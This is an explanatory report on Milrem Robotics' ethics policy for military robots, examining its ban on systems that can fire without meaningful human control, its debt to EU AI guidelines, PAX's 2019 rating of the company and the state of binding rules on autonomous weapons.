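# Milrem Robotics' ethical principles for military robots

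## Milrem Robotics and the origin of its ethics policy

Milrem Robotics' *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions* is a single web page that sets ethical rules for the Estonian military robot maker's own work. Its five principles are trustworthiness, quality of life and sustainability, meaningful human control, ethical partnerships, and commitment of all stakeholders. Its central rule bans developing any system that can fire a weapon without meaningful human control. "Systems with intelligent functions" is the company's name for robots and software that do some tasks, such as driving, without continuous human steering.

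Milrem was founded in 2013. Its systems are in service or in robotics programmes in 20 countries, according to estonia.ee's company profile, *Milrem Robotics*. The profile gives the firm's mission as "to enhance combat effectiveness through advanced robotics", while the ethics policy opens with robots that "support peace and prosperity in the World". The flagship product is THeMIS, a tracked unmanned ground vehicle driven by a remote operator or its own software. Its modular design lets customers equip it for tasks ranging from combat to intelligence or logistics, according to Defence iQ's company entry, *Milrem Robotics*.

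### Autonomy, weapons and human control

People often confuse "unmanned" with "autonomous". Pekarev (2024) likens an unmanned platform to a body and autonomy to a brain, which makes decisions by algorithm, in the University of Tartu doctoral thesis *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*. A THeMIS that a soldier steers remotely is unmanned but has little or no autonomy.

The purpose of the autonomy also matters. Milrem sells an "Intelligent Functions Kit" that lets a vehicle drive itself, and Defense Mirror's *Milrem Robotics* records that Sweden bought a cargo THeMIS with this kit in 2024. Such a vehicle steers itself but does not decide whom to shoot, and the international argument over "killer robots" is about that second kind of decision. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023), an analysis for the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, describes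 how Estonia has argued in United Nations talks that the functions to watch are selecting and engaging targets, while navigation and mobility matter less.

The two definitions of an autonomous weapon system that Idarand calls the most widely used both describe a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines it by what triggers the strike, which is sensor data matching a general "target profile". Under either definition, a robot that drives itself to a ridge is not an autonomous weapon system if a soldier watching through its camera picks the target and fires. A robot that the soldier drives by remote control looks less advanced, but it qualifies if its turret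 shoots at whatever fits a stored profile.

*The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, a white paper by Azzano, Boria and colleagues at Airbus on Europe's planned Future Combat Air System, uses engineers' three usual labels for the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person decides and acts. With a human on the loop, the system decides and acts while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in.

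International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, underlies the debate. It requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians (distinction), to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military aim (proportionality), and to take care to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an attack (precaution). It binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether using a new weapon would break the law before they adopt it, and a manufacturer's ethics policy does not replace that review.

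"Meaningful human control" is the hardest of these terms because it has no agreed definition. It generally means that people keep real, informed control over the use of force, and the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) holds that both law and ethics demand this. Official texts define the phrase differently. According to the Legal Affairs Committee in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on guidelines for military and civilian use, control means that humans can correct or disable a system. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which Idarand quotes, applies the phrase more narrowly, to decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. An operator with an off switch might satisfy the committee's wording, but it is much less clear that the same operator would satisfy the regulation, which requires control over the choice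 of target.

Idarand considers the phrase still too vague. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also finds it too vague and makes the same complaint about most policy proposals for AI in war, according to *What kinds of human involvement are necessary...*, a summary of her article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Milrem's ban has the same problem because the company uses the term throughout and never defines it.

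### How Milrem came to write the policy

Milrem's ethics policy page has no date or named author, and no company announcement or press report of its release has been found in English or Estonian. It is not publicly known whether engineers, lawyers or the marketing department wrote the policy, or whether anyone outside the company saw a draft. Milrem's statement that it appreciates initiatives "from inside and from outside the company" is about feedback on its products and services, so it is not evidence that outsiders helped with the policy.

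The best clue to the policy's date is that Milrem names the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence as an influence. The European Commission set up this group in June 2018 and appointed 52 members from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations. The group presented its main product, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, on 8 April 2019. Several of Milrem's sentences follow the guidelines so closely that the company must have had some version of the text. A first draft had been public since December 2018, so the policy probably, but not certainly, dates from April 2019 or later.

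The latest likely date for the policy rests on a remark by Idarand, who says the policy helped Milrem earn a "highly responsible" rank in a survey that the Dutch peace organisation PAX published in November 2019. If he is right, the policy existed by then, and Milrem wrote it within months of the guidelines. But Idarand was writing more than three years later and gives no publication date for the policy. He may have assumed that a page he read in 2023 was already there in 2019. The evidence therefore supports 2019 only as a probable date. The earliest confirmed date for the policy is 12 January 2023, when Idarand consulted the page.

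As for motive, Idarand offers an outsider's explanation. Companies that build autonomous systems for armies need to show the public that they know about the ethical and legal problems, and a code of conduct helps them avoid a public rebuke. He had reasons to think the pressure was real. Google's employees had protested until the company withdrew from a defence contract in 2018, and the rules for European defence money were starting to exclude some autonomous weapons. In a poll by the Estonian Military Academy, 89% of respondents found it unacceptable to delegate life-and-death decisions to such weapons, though 60% would accept armed unmanned ground vehicles under strict regulation. A policy that permits armed robots and insists on human control sits comfortably with both answers. (The academy published the poll in January 2022, so it cannot have prompted a policy written in 2019.)

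A company code also fits the Estonian government's position that existing humanitarian law is enough and a new treaty on autonomous weapons is unnecessary. Estonian experts in AI and military robotics told Idarand that they also preferred a softer approach, one that involved engineers as well as lawyers. A voluntary policy was therefore easy for an Estonian robotics firm to adopt at the time, though this does not prove why Milrem adopted one.

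The passages on trustworthiness and meaningful human control that Idarand quoted in January 2023, including the ban, appear word for word in a May 2024 copy of the page, which had moved to a new address. The ban therefore stayed in place through a change of owner, since the Emirati arms company EDGE Group announced its purchase of a majority stake in February 2023, according to Defense Mirror. There is no earlier text to compare for the other three principles, and Milrem may have revised any of the five since May 2024.

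### What Milrem took from the EU expert group

Milrem says the expert group's work influenced it "first and foremost". This understates the influence, because much of the policy repeats the introduction to the group's guidelines with the nouns changed. The expert group calls AI "a promising means to increase human flourishing", and Milrem calls its products "a promising means to increase human quality of life". Both texts then cite the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and list the same examples in the same order, from gender balance and climate change to health, mobility and indicators of social cohesion. Both say that the systems must be "human-centric" and serve humanity and the common good, call trust the "bedrock" of societies, and warn of risks that people must handle "appropriately and proportionately".

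Milrem changed parts of the text it copied from the expert group. It added the goal of "ensuring enduring peace in the world" to the sentence on human-centric systems, and placed the whole sentence directly after its commitment to humanitarian law. The expert group wanted to minimise the risks that AI systems create, but Milrem wrote of minimising "any risks to the Meaningful Human Control", which shifts the protection from the people a system might harm to the control itself. Milrem was evidently trying to turn a general text about AI into one about weapons, and used meaningful human control to connect the two.

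Milrem borrowed mostly from the guidelines' introduction, where the expert group explains its hopes for AI. It took much less from the practical part, a list of seven requirements that an AI system should meet.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Counterpart in Milrem's policy |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Meaningful human control, but no choice between a human in, on or out of the loop |
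| Technical robustness and safety | Partial: human safety and quality assurance, with nothing on security, accuracy or a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | None |
| Transparency | A promise of dialogue with society, but nothing on traceable or explainable decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Gender balance, as one of the UN goals; nothing on bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | A principle of its own, including clean technologies |
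| Accountability | The word occurs once, in a clause about monitoring sustainability; nothing on audits or redress |

Milrem's policy keeps the guidelines' requirement on societal and environmental well-being nearly intact and makes human oversight central. It leaves out the most on transparency and accountability, which is odd for a maker of armed robots. If a robot's software marks the wrong person as a target and an operator approves the shot, investigators will want a record of what the software detected and what the operator saw. The European Commission's summary of the guidelines includes requirements for traceability and auditability, which would provide that record.

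Azzano and colleagues, engineers at Airbus, found that much of the expert group's guidance carried over to defence, even if it was written mainly for civilian AI such as credit scoring or medical software. Privacy is perhaps an exception. The guidelines come with an assessment list that developers can use to check their own systems. It originally had 131 questions, and the group issued a final version in July 2020. The engineers used the list's chapters on transparency and accountability to assess software that detects, recognises and identifies targets, and found that about 90% of the questions applied in full.

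The test was small, covering one use and two of the seven requirements, and the engineers left open whether the list needs tailoring for defence. They also showed only that the questions were relevant, not that the combat air system would pass. Still, the two chapters they chose cover topics that Milrem's policy barely addresses, so the guidelines' civilian origin does not explain the gap well. Brevity may explain it better. Milrem wrote one page, and it claimed only to be influenced by the expert group, not to comply with its guidelines.

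No law required the company to go further. The guidelines are voluntary, and the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 did not cover military uses, as Idarand points out. Milrem chose to adopt a civilian standard that did not apply to its field, and could choose how much of it to use. Because the standard was civilian, the borrowed parts offer little guidance on shooting. A sentence on gender balance or clean technology does not help an engineer decide what a weapon station may do by itself. Only Milrem's own few sentences about human control and humanitarian law bear on that question.

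The guidelines mentioned weapons in one place, which Milrem did not take up. According to Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, the final version backed the European Parliament's call for a legally binding international instrument to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In its 2018 resolution, the Parliament had asked for meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons and for negotiations on a treaty. Milrem's policy includes human control but does not mention treaty negotiations.

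## What the policy commits the company to

Milrem Robotics' one firm promise about weapons is not to develop "any system capable of firing a weapon without Meaningful Human Control". Its other statements about control, responsibility and law are less specific, and some are too vague for the company to violate.

### A belief, a demand and a ban

The passage on human control opens with a belief that such control "should always be maintained over any robotic systems". This is the broadest statement in the policy, since it also covers unarmed robots such as cargo carriers. But Milrem can hold this belief without acting on it, and nobody could show that the company had violated it.

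Milrem calls control a "rigorous requirement" for all platforms and payloads, and it demands that staff, clients and partners commit to upholding it. Including payloads is useful because on an armed robot the payload is the weapon station, which another firm may have built. Milrem does not explain how a client makes this commitment, whether by signing a contract clause or simply by buying the robot, and it names no consequence for refusing. Further down the page, Milrem uses weaker wording, saying it "intends" its clients and partners to benefit from trustworthy robots while committing to the same values.

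Only the ban rules anything out, and it applies only to development. Without breaking the letter of the ban, Milrem could sell a weapon that another company had developed, or a customer could rewrite the software of a robot that had left the factory with human control intact. The demand on clients and partners may be meant to close this gap, but it does so poorly because it carries no consequences. By contrast, the ICRC holds that changing a weapon in a way that affects its use calls for a new legal review, even if the original passed, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*.

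Milrem attributes the ban to "Milrem's Ethics Policy", which is not the title of the page. This may be a loose name for the page itself, which ends with a similar reference to "our ethical policy". If the policy is a separate document, it might contain the definitions and procedures that the page lacks, but the public has only a one-line summary of it.

The strictest words in the ban are "capable of", because they stop Milrem's engineers from building a gun that can fire by itself, even if soldiers would keep that mode switched off. The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons settled on the same test in September 2026, when it agreed to characterise them as weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by the human operating the system. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous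 Weapon Systems* (2026) that this makes the scope much wider. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, but on a literal reading of the new text, a sensor or computer could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data to one.

Milrem's policy also leaves open whether building one part of a banned system counts as developing it. Suppose Milrem builds a vehicle, a second company adds the gun and a third supplies software that picks targets. The finished robot can fire without human control, but Milrem developed only the vehicle.

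In another respect Milrem went further than the diplomats. Its ban can apply to any weapon that fires, while their wording covers only weapons that kill and have a target. The ban therefore extends to defensive devices that shoot down incoming anti-tank missiles. Armies already mount these devices on vehicles, and they work too fast for a person to approve each shot. Whether Milrem could build one depends on what it means by meaningful human control.

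### Two readings of meaningful human control

Milrem does not define the term, so readers have to supply a definition. The most practical one comes from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) requires the people using a weapon to be reasonably certain what effects it will have where they use it, and to exercise judgement and intent in each specific attack.

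Users can meet these requirements through a mix of measures. Some limit the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, the area it covers, how long it runs and when it shuts itself down. Others control the surroundings, such as fences and warnings that keep civilians away. The rest depend on people who watch the weapon and can step in. Boulanin and colleagues tried combinations on fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single mix is likely to suit every situation.

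A developer's ban can make human control possible but cannot provide it, because a manufacturer controls only part of what that control requires. Milrem can build in a timer, a boundary, an off switch and a clear display, and it can train the operators. It cannot clear civilians out of an area or judge whether an attack there is worth the harm. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

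On a narrow reading, meaningful human control requires a person to decide on each target before each shot. A broad reading also allows a person to release a weapon within limits tight enough to make its effects predictable. The narrow reading produces a stricter ban.

Milrem's wording fits the broad reading better. The company wants human control over every robotic system, and it sells a kit that lets vehicles drive themselves. Nobody approves each steering decision, so control over a self-driving carrier can only mean supervision and limits. If the capitalised term has the same meaning in the ban two sentences later, the policy also allows a weapon that fires under supervision and limits. The policy doesn't state a stricter standard for weapons than for driving, though Milrem may well have intended one and most readers would expect it.

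### Three robots, as an illustration

The three robots below are invented and don't represent Milrem products. The Escort drives itself alongside a patrol, while a soldier aims and fires its gun by remote control. The Spotter searches for targets, proposes them, and fires when a person approves. The Sentry attacks whatever matches its target profile, within an area and a period that an officer has authorised.

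| Robot | Narrow reading: a person decides on each target | Broad reading: a person sets limits that make the effects predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Escort | Allowed | Allowed |
| Spotter | Allowed if the person really weighs each target and nobody can switch approval off | Allowed, even with hasty approval, if other limits are tight enough |
| Sentry | Banned | Allowed only if the limits go well beyond area and time |

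The Escort can drive itself and still comply with the policy. HCSS (2021), a Dutch think tank, gives movement control as an example of a function that armed forces could automate without raising major ethical concerns. The weak point is the radio link to the gun. Boulanin and colleagues note that the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, and that a longer delay means less direct control. An enemy can also jam the link. The Escort complies on both readings of the policy if it holds its fire when the signal drops, but a version that kept shooting would be a Sentry.

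Staffing matters as well. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run such machines safely:

N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. One Escort with one gun would need three people, and four such Escorts would need nine. An army that buys robots to save soldiers will be tempted to use fewer people, and nothing in Milrem's policy would stop it.

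The Spotter is harder to judge. Boulanin and colleagues treat such a robot as remotely controlled if the person gives each target adequate thought, but as in effect an autonomous weapon if the person only rubber-stamps the machine's choice. Rubber-stamping is a real danger because people tend to trust automation too much, and they watch a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be. Improving the Spotter's software could therefore make its supervision worse. The same robot might comply when it proposes one target an hour and fail when it proposes ten a minute, so the manufacturer cannot know in advance whether it will comply in use.

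The ban's effect depends mostly on the words "capable of." The Spotter already finds the target, aims and fires, and the approval is one step in its software. If a customer can turn that step off in a menu, on the narrow reading Milrem broke its ban by building the robot, even if every army leaves the step on. If removing the step would take new code, the robot complies when it leaves the factory. Anyone who writes that code later is modifying the robot, and the ban does not mention modification.

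The Sentry is an autonomous weapon system under both of the common definitions, the Pentagon's and the ICRC's. The narrow reading bans it. On the broad reading, whether it is allowed depends largely on what it shoots at. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user can sometimes assume that everything matching the target profile is a lawful target. The profile must cover only things that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles or warships, and the user must be reasonably sure that this will not change while the weapon is running. A bridge does not qualify, because it is a lawful target only in some circumstances. People do not qualify either, since a soldier can surrender at any moment. For weapons aimed at people, Boulanin and colleagues think greater control by a human supervisor or operator is likely to be necessary in all circumstances. It is not enough for an officer to authorise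 an area and a period.

Supervision also has limits. American Patriot air defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, which Boulanin and colleagues blame on operators' failure to regain awareness of the situation in time. A commander later asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The Sentry also shows a mismatch in Milrem's sentence. On the ICRC and SIPRI account, control depends partly on where people use a weapon, but "capable of" refers to the machine. The same Sentry might be under control in a fenced strip of desert and out of control in a village. Milrem's wording allows two approaches. If Milrem takes "capable of" literally, it has to judge the robot by how it would behave in the village. The ban then rules out nearly every Sentry, even on the broad reading, except designs that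 cannot do much harm anywhere, such as one that fires only at incoming rockets. If Milrem instead trusts the customer to choose a suitable place, it could build an autonomous weapon system and still say that it had kept its promise.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Milrem names nobody, inside or outside the company, who would answer for the deaths if the Sentry destroyed a family's car because the car matched its target profile. The company mentions accountability only once, in relation to sustainability goals.

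The law partly explains this omission. As Boulanin and colleagues explain, the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must apply humanitarian law, and a supplier cannot take over that duty. Nor can anyone pass it to the robot. The UN expert group's 2019 guiding principles affirm that humans must keep responsibility because accountability cannot be transferred to machines (Blanchard and Goussac, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

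But the same set of principles calls for accountability in developing these weapons as well as in deploying and using them. In the car example, the manufacturer may be the only one who knows who wrote the target profile and what the tests showed about civilian vehicles. Milrem could have named the person who approves such design decisions and promised to hand over the records after an incident, without taking on any of the commander's responsibility.

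### Lawful use and the review of new weapons

Milrem commits itself to serving "the cause of upholding the core principles of International Humanitarian Law" (the law of war). This pledge of support is weaker than a promise that Milrem's products will be fit for lawful use, or that the company will refuse a buyer who is likely to break the law. The policy contains no conditions on exports and no checks on what customers do with the robots. It also does not mention legal reviews of weapons, which many of Milrem's customers must carry out.

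That duty, set out in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, before it adopts one, and also covers new means and methods of warfare. The review must check whether their use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty applies in peacetime as well as in war, which is unusual for a rule of humanitarian law. The vast majority of states have joined the protocol, according to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*.

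Milrem cannot carry out the review for its customers, but it can make it easier or harder. If a defence ministry wanted to buy the Spotter, its lawyers would ask how often the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, how well it works in snow, and how long the operator has to decide. The manufacturer would have much of that information. SIPRI describes reviews of weapons with autonomous features as technically difficult and expensive, because they require complex tests of performance and of the risk of losing control. Boulanin and colleagues add that a weapon can pass only if people can understand, predict and explain how it works. A promise to share test results with buyers, and to warn them when an update changes how a weapon behaves, would do more for humanitarian law than the pledge Milrem made.

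A company also cannot assume that its customers' reviews will catch what its own policy misses. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which takes its name from the provision, argued that national reviews are not enough to address concerns about autonomous weapons. Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, praised the duty to conduct reviews but regretted how little guidance comes with it, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*.

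### Enforcement, and the case for a short statement

Milrem's policy names no officer responsible for applying it. It provides for no audits or penalties, and apart from its invitation to comment on products and services, it gives staff and clients no channel for reporting a breach. An engineer whose manager asked for a way to skip the Spotter's approval step could point to the ban, but would not learn from the policy whom to tell or what protection to expect.

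There is a reasonable case for keeping such a document short. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt observe in *Taming the Killer Robot* that company leaders and military commanders both turn to sets of principles for moral guidance. An engineer can remember one sentence and quote it in a meeting. The right mix of control measures also varies with the weapon and the place, so a detailed definition of control might be wrong for many of the robots it covered. Technical rules can go into contracts or separate guidelines, such as the best-practice guidelines HCSS recommended for armed forces that outsource development to contractors.

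Governments had no agreed definition for Milrem to borrow either. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates at the UN talks in September 2025 were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant. In November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend the next two years drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026), so a binding definition is still some way off.

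These arguments justify leaving out a technical standard but not the means of enforcement, because a company can name a responsible officer and an address for complaints in one line, however it defines meaningful human control. Milrem may have such arrangements internally, perhaps in the "Ethics Policy" the page mentions, but buyers and citizens who read only the public text cannot rely on them.

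## How outside observers rated the policy and voluntary statements like it

In November 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX gave Milrem the top rating in a study of 50 arms producers. PAX is critical of the industry. It helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and works towards a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control, according to PAX's *Killer Robots*. But it also wanted more companies to state their positions publicly, which gave it a reason to be generous to those that did.

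### What PAX measured

*Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) covers 50 companies, chosen for the size of their military sales or because they supplied products relevant to increasingly autonomous weapons. PAX asked each company whether it was researching, developing or producing lethal autonomous weapons or key components of them. It also asked whether the company had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to such weapons and, if so, whether it could share it. PAX also reviewed public sources on the companies' products and military contracts (*The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines*, Global Issues, 2019).

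PAX then ranked the companies by whether they develop relevant technology, work on increasingly autonomous weapons, and have committed not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons.

| Rating | Companies | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 4 | Explained in its reply how it ensures human control |
| Medium concern | 16 | Works on relevant technology and explained how it ensures human control, or is not known to work on it and did not reply |
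| High concern | 30 | Works on relevant technology and gave no meaningful reply |

The four best-practice companies were Milrem, Leonardo of Italy, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo.

Under these rules, a company's rating depended heavily on whether it answered the email. Eleven companies responded, and eight of them answered the questions. Four of those eight got the top rating. The other four (BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, ST Engineering and Thales) had less clear positions and were presumably placed in the medium group. If so, all 30 companies of high concern had either not replied or declined to take part. Slijper notes that PAX's email to one of them, the Chinese producer CASC, bounced, so CASC may never have seen the questions.

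The gap between best practice and medium concern is smaller, and wording seems to have decided which rating a company received. PAX listed QinetiQ and BAE as working on the same armed drone, Taranis. QinetiQ described a policy that bans firing without a human. BAE wrote only that it agreed with its customers on the need for human "input" when force is used, and Slijper objects that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control". A year earlier, BAE had told a German campaign group that there should always be a human in the loop for such decisions. BAE might have received a better rating if it had sent PAX that earlier statement.

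PAX gave its top rating for a clear answer and did not claim to have checked how the companies behaved. Slijper concedes that some of the four may still make partly autonomous weapons. The ranking also does not account for controversial export destinations, so a company that sold remote-controlled guns to a government at war with its own citizens could still have been rated best practice.

### What Milrem told PAX

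Milrem replied in two emails, on 25 and 27 September 2019. In the first, it gave its "clear position" that humans should always keep control over all defence systems, including weapons, and said its research and development followed this position. PAX asked what that meant for Milrem's vehicles. A spokesperson answered that the company was developing autonomy only for mobility. The spokesperson said the software let a vehicle drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, so it was "simply not possible to autonomously target".

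This second answer is more useful because someone with access to the software could check its claim about the machines. But it covers only what Milrem was developing in September 2019, not later products.

PAX accepted the distinction between driving and targeting, and does not regard autonomous navigation as necessarily a problem. *Autonomy in weapons systems*, an online lesson on arms control, says that the "Follow me" mode of Milrem's Type-X, a 12-tonne robot that can carry an autocannon, already shifts the first step of the targeting cycle from human to machine. That is a strict view, since a vehicle following a soldier is not looking for an enemy. But if it is right, using autonomy "only for mobility" can still give the machine part of the targeting process.

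Milrem also told PAX that it always chose partners who "share and adhere to the same values". This is hard to reconcile with PAX's own ratings. Slijper names Lockheed Martin and Raytheon among the companies that had tested weapons on Milrem's THeMIS vehicle, and PAX rated both as high concern. PAX could find no clear policy at either company, though that doesn't mean they rejected human control. Milrem may have known more about its partners than PAX did, but outsiders have no way to test its assurance, which Slijper printed without comment.

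### A ban worded like QinetiQ's

QinetiQ told PAX that its policy bans developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". Milrem's ban uses the same wording, except that it ends with "Meaningful Human Control" instead of "human intervention", and no source explains the similarity.

QinetiQ's phrase "human intervention" is a weak requirement on its own, since an officer who switches a machine on in the morning has arguably intervened. But QinetiQ explained that with its armed ground robot, the Titan Strike, only highly trained military personnel can decide on acquiring targets and firing. That would exclude the Sentry, the invented robot in the previous section that attacks whatever matches its target profile. Milrem's wording sounds more demanding, but the company has published no such explanation, so it is unclear whether its ban covers the Sentry.

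QinetiQ also told PAX that the company's ethics committee developed its policy and the main board approved it for the whole group. There is no comparable public information about how Milrem's policy was developed or approved.

### Did PAX rate the policy at all?

PAX has no "highly responsible" rank, although Idarand says the policy helped Milrem earn one. He cites only Slijper's study, so he was probably paraphrasing "best practice" from memory or from someone else's summary.

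The claim that the policy helped is more doubtful, because Slijper never mentions the policy. PAX had asked each company for a position or policy and invited it to share the text. QinetiQ described a policy and Arquus said it had one, but Milrem, as quoted, gave only a position. The quotations from Milrem also don't include the phrase "meaningful human control", which PAX used in the questionnaire and Milrem uses throughout the policy.

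If the policy had been online that September, the obvious reply would have been a link to it. Perhaps the spokesperson did send one and Slijper left it out. The study doesn't rule out a policy written before November 2019, but it makes a policy that early less likely than Idarand's remark alone would suggest. It does establish that Milrem already held the central belief. The sentence in the first email is so close to the one in the policy that either could be a rewording of the other. The policy has "Meaningful Human Control" where the email has "human control", and "any robotic systems" where the email has "all defense systems".

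Very few outside observers have assessed the policy itself. PAX based its rating of Milrem on the company's emails. Idarand quotes two passages with approval but doesn't examine what they commit Milrem to. There are no other known published assessments, though comments on a small company's web page could easily have appeared in places that are hard to search.

PAX published criteria that anyone can use to assess the policy. Slijper recommends that companies commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons and back this commitment with a policy. The policy should require an ethics committee to assess every new project, make meaningful human control an integral part of design, and ensure that contracts, above all with defence ministries and other arms producers, forbid using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Employees should also know what they are working on and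 be free to discuss their concerns.

Milrem Robotics does well on PAX's recommendation to commit publicly. It also calls human control a requirement for all platforms and payloads, which comes close to meeting the recommendation on design. Its policy mentions no ethics committee, contract clause or way for employees to raise concerns. The policy would therefore rate decently on intent but poorly on implementation. PAX published the recommendations together with the ratings, so no company could have followed them in time for the survey, but Milrem has had seven years since then to do so.

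### What the Estonian public would accept

Idarand values company codes partly because they build trust among citizens, and he draws on a survey by the Estonian Military Academy to show what Estonians think. The academy carried it out for iMUGS, an EU-sponsored project on unmanned ground vehicles. Its main findings, as Idarand reports them, were these:

| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
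| Delegating life-and-death decisions to autonomous weapons is unacceptable | 89% |
| Do not trust machines to tell civilians from combatants | 85% |
| Human supervision is necessary for trust in machines | 83% |
| Armed unmanned ground vehicles are acceptable under strict regulation | 60% |
| Support a ban on armed unmanned ground vehicles | 20% |
| Do not believe governments will reach an agreement on the issue | 77% |

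Milrem's policy fits these answers, but the 60% accepted armed robots only if they were strictly regulated, and a company's voluntary policy is not regulation. The survey does not show whether one would satisfy these people. Many of them might want a law and doubt that they will get one, which is consistent with the 77%.

Fewer than 30% of respondents trusted information from non-governmental organisations, the EU or the UN, so a good rating from PAX would probably impress few Estonians. Respondents tended to trust experts more.

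The survey's underlying data are not public, and the academy ran it as part of a project to develop the kind of vehicle it asked about. Idarand himself warns that people respond differently to "killer robots" than to weapons that protect friendly troops. The 89% figure would still be a majority after correcting for some loaded wording, but the 60% figure might not.

### The dispute over voluntary statements

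Idarand thinks that the maker's responsibility grows with the sophistication of the weapon. Private companies now do most of the development, so their engineers will often be the first to run into an ethical or legal problem. A code of conduct can reduce some of the risk at that stage, provided the company turns its high standards into practical requirements for engineers. Milrem has not publicly shown that it does this.

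This reflects a wider preference for non-binding rules. Idarand argues that a binding treaty is politically unrealistic and unnecessary, since humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. He adds that a treaty would need credible verification, which is very difficult because investigators who examine a drone after an attack can seldom tell whether the drone or a remote operator chose the target. Voluntary norms are quicker to agree on and easier to update as the technology changes.

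The point about verification is sound, but it also weakens the case for company codes. If inspectors working under a treaty could not tell whether a weapon had fired autonomously, a customer or journalist relying on a company's web page would be even less able to. A treaty could at least give someone the right to inspect the software.

Critics whom Idarand cites accept voluntary measures only as a supplement to binding rules. Because such measures are so hard to enforce, the critics regard them as "aspirational statements of a standard of behaviour". PAX largely agrees. It addressed its recommendations to arms producers "in the meantime", while states worked on a ban. Slijper expects each new company statement to strengthen the norm that humans must control the choice of targets, but he fears that without a ban, an arms race will push less responsible companies to take the human out of the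 loop.

Milrem Robotics wants its clients and partners to gain "competitive advantages" from trustworthy systems, so it assumes that buyers will reward restraint, while Slijper assumes that buyers in an arms race will favor speed. An army whose remote-controlled robots keep losing their signal to heavy jamming has a strong reason to want a weapon that can finish the attack alone. In that market a promise like Milrem's costs the company sales, and a law that also bound its competitors would protect it. Perhaps for this reason, a ban has support from industry as well as campaigners. In early 2019 the German industry association BDI called on its government to push for a binding ban on systems that let a machine make the final decision to use a weapon against humans.

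Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes policymakers who prefer wholesale change because they think overly modest steps close off later chances for something better. With company codes like Milrem's, the worry would be that governments cite them as proof that no law is needed. Estonia already considers a new treaty unnecessary, but there is no sign that Milrem's page influenced that view.

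A compromise would be to keep the principles voluntary but have outsiders test the equipment. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including traceability, reliability under testing, and the ability to avoid unintended consequences. Idarand suggests that the alliance's new test centres could check whether equipment meets them. If such a centre had examined a Milrem robot, its findings would be more useful than the PAX rating because they would be about the robot itself.

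### Where binding rules have got to

The European Union's 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no "possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking targets in strikes against humans. This restriction is stronger than Milrem's ban in some respects and weaker in others.

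| | European Defence Fund exclusion | Milrem's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Every project that seeks money from the fund | Milrem |
| What it stops | EU funding for development | Development itself |
| Weapons covered | Lethal autonomous weapons used in strikes against humans | Any system that can fire a weapon |
| Test | Human control must be possible | Firing without human control must be impossible |
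| Consequence of a breach | No funding | None stated |

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the Spotter, the invented robot that proposes targets and fires once a person approves, has a menu setting that lets the customer turn off the approval step. Human control over the choice of target is possible, so on a literal reading the fund could pay for the robot. The robot can also fire without that control, so on the narrow reading of Milrem's ban the company may not build it. Milrem's wording is stricter here, but only the fund can enforce its test. Even then, a company refused EU money is still free to build the weapon with other funding.

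The exclusion is also evidence that campaigning works. Idarand, who dislikes the result, attributes the European Parliament's position on autonomous weapons to the views of non-governmental organisations and non-European states, and notes that this position became part of EU regulation. Whoever decides on a borderline application will have to settle what "meaningful human control" means, whereas nobody has to settle its meaning for Milrem's policy.

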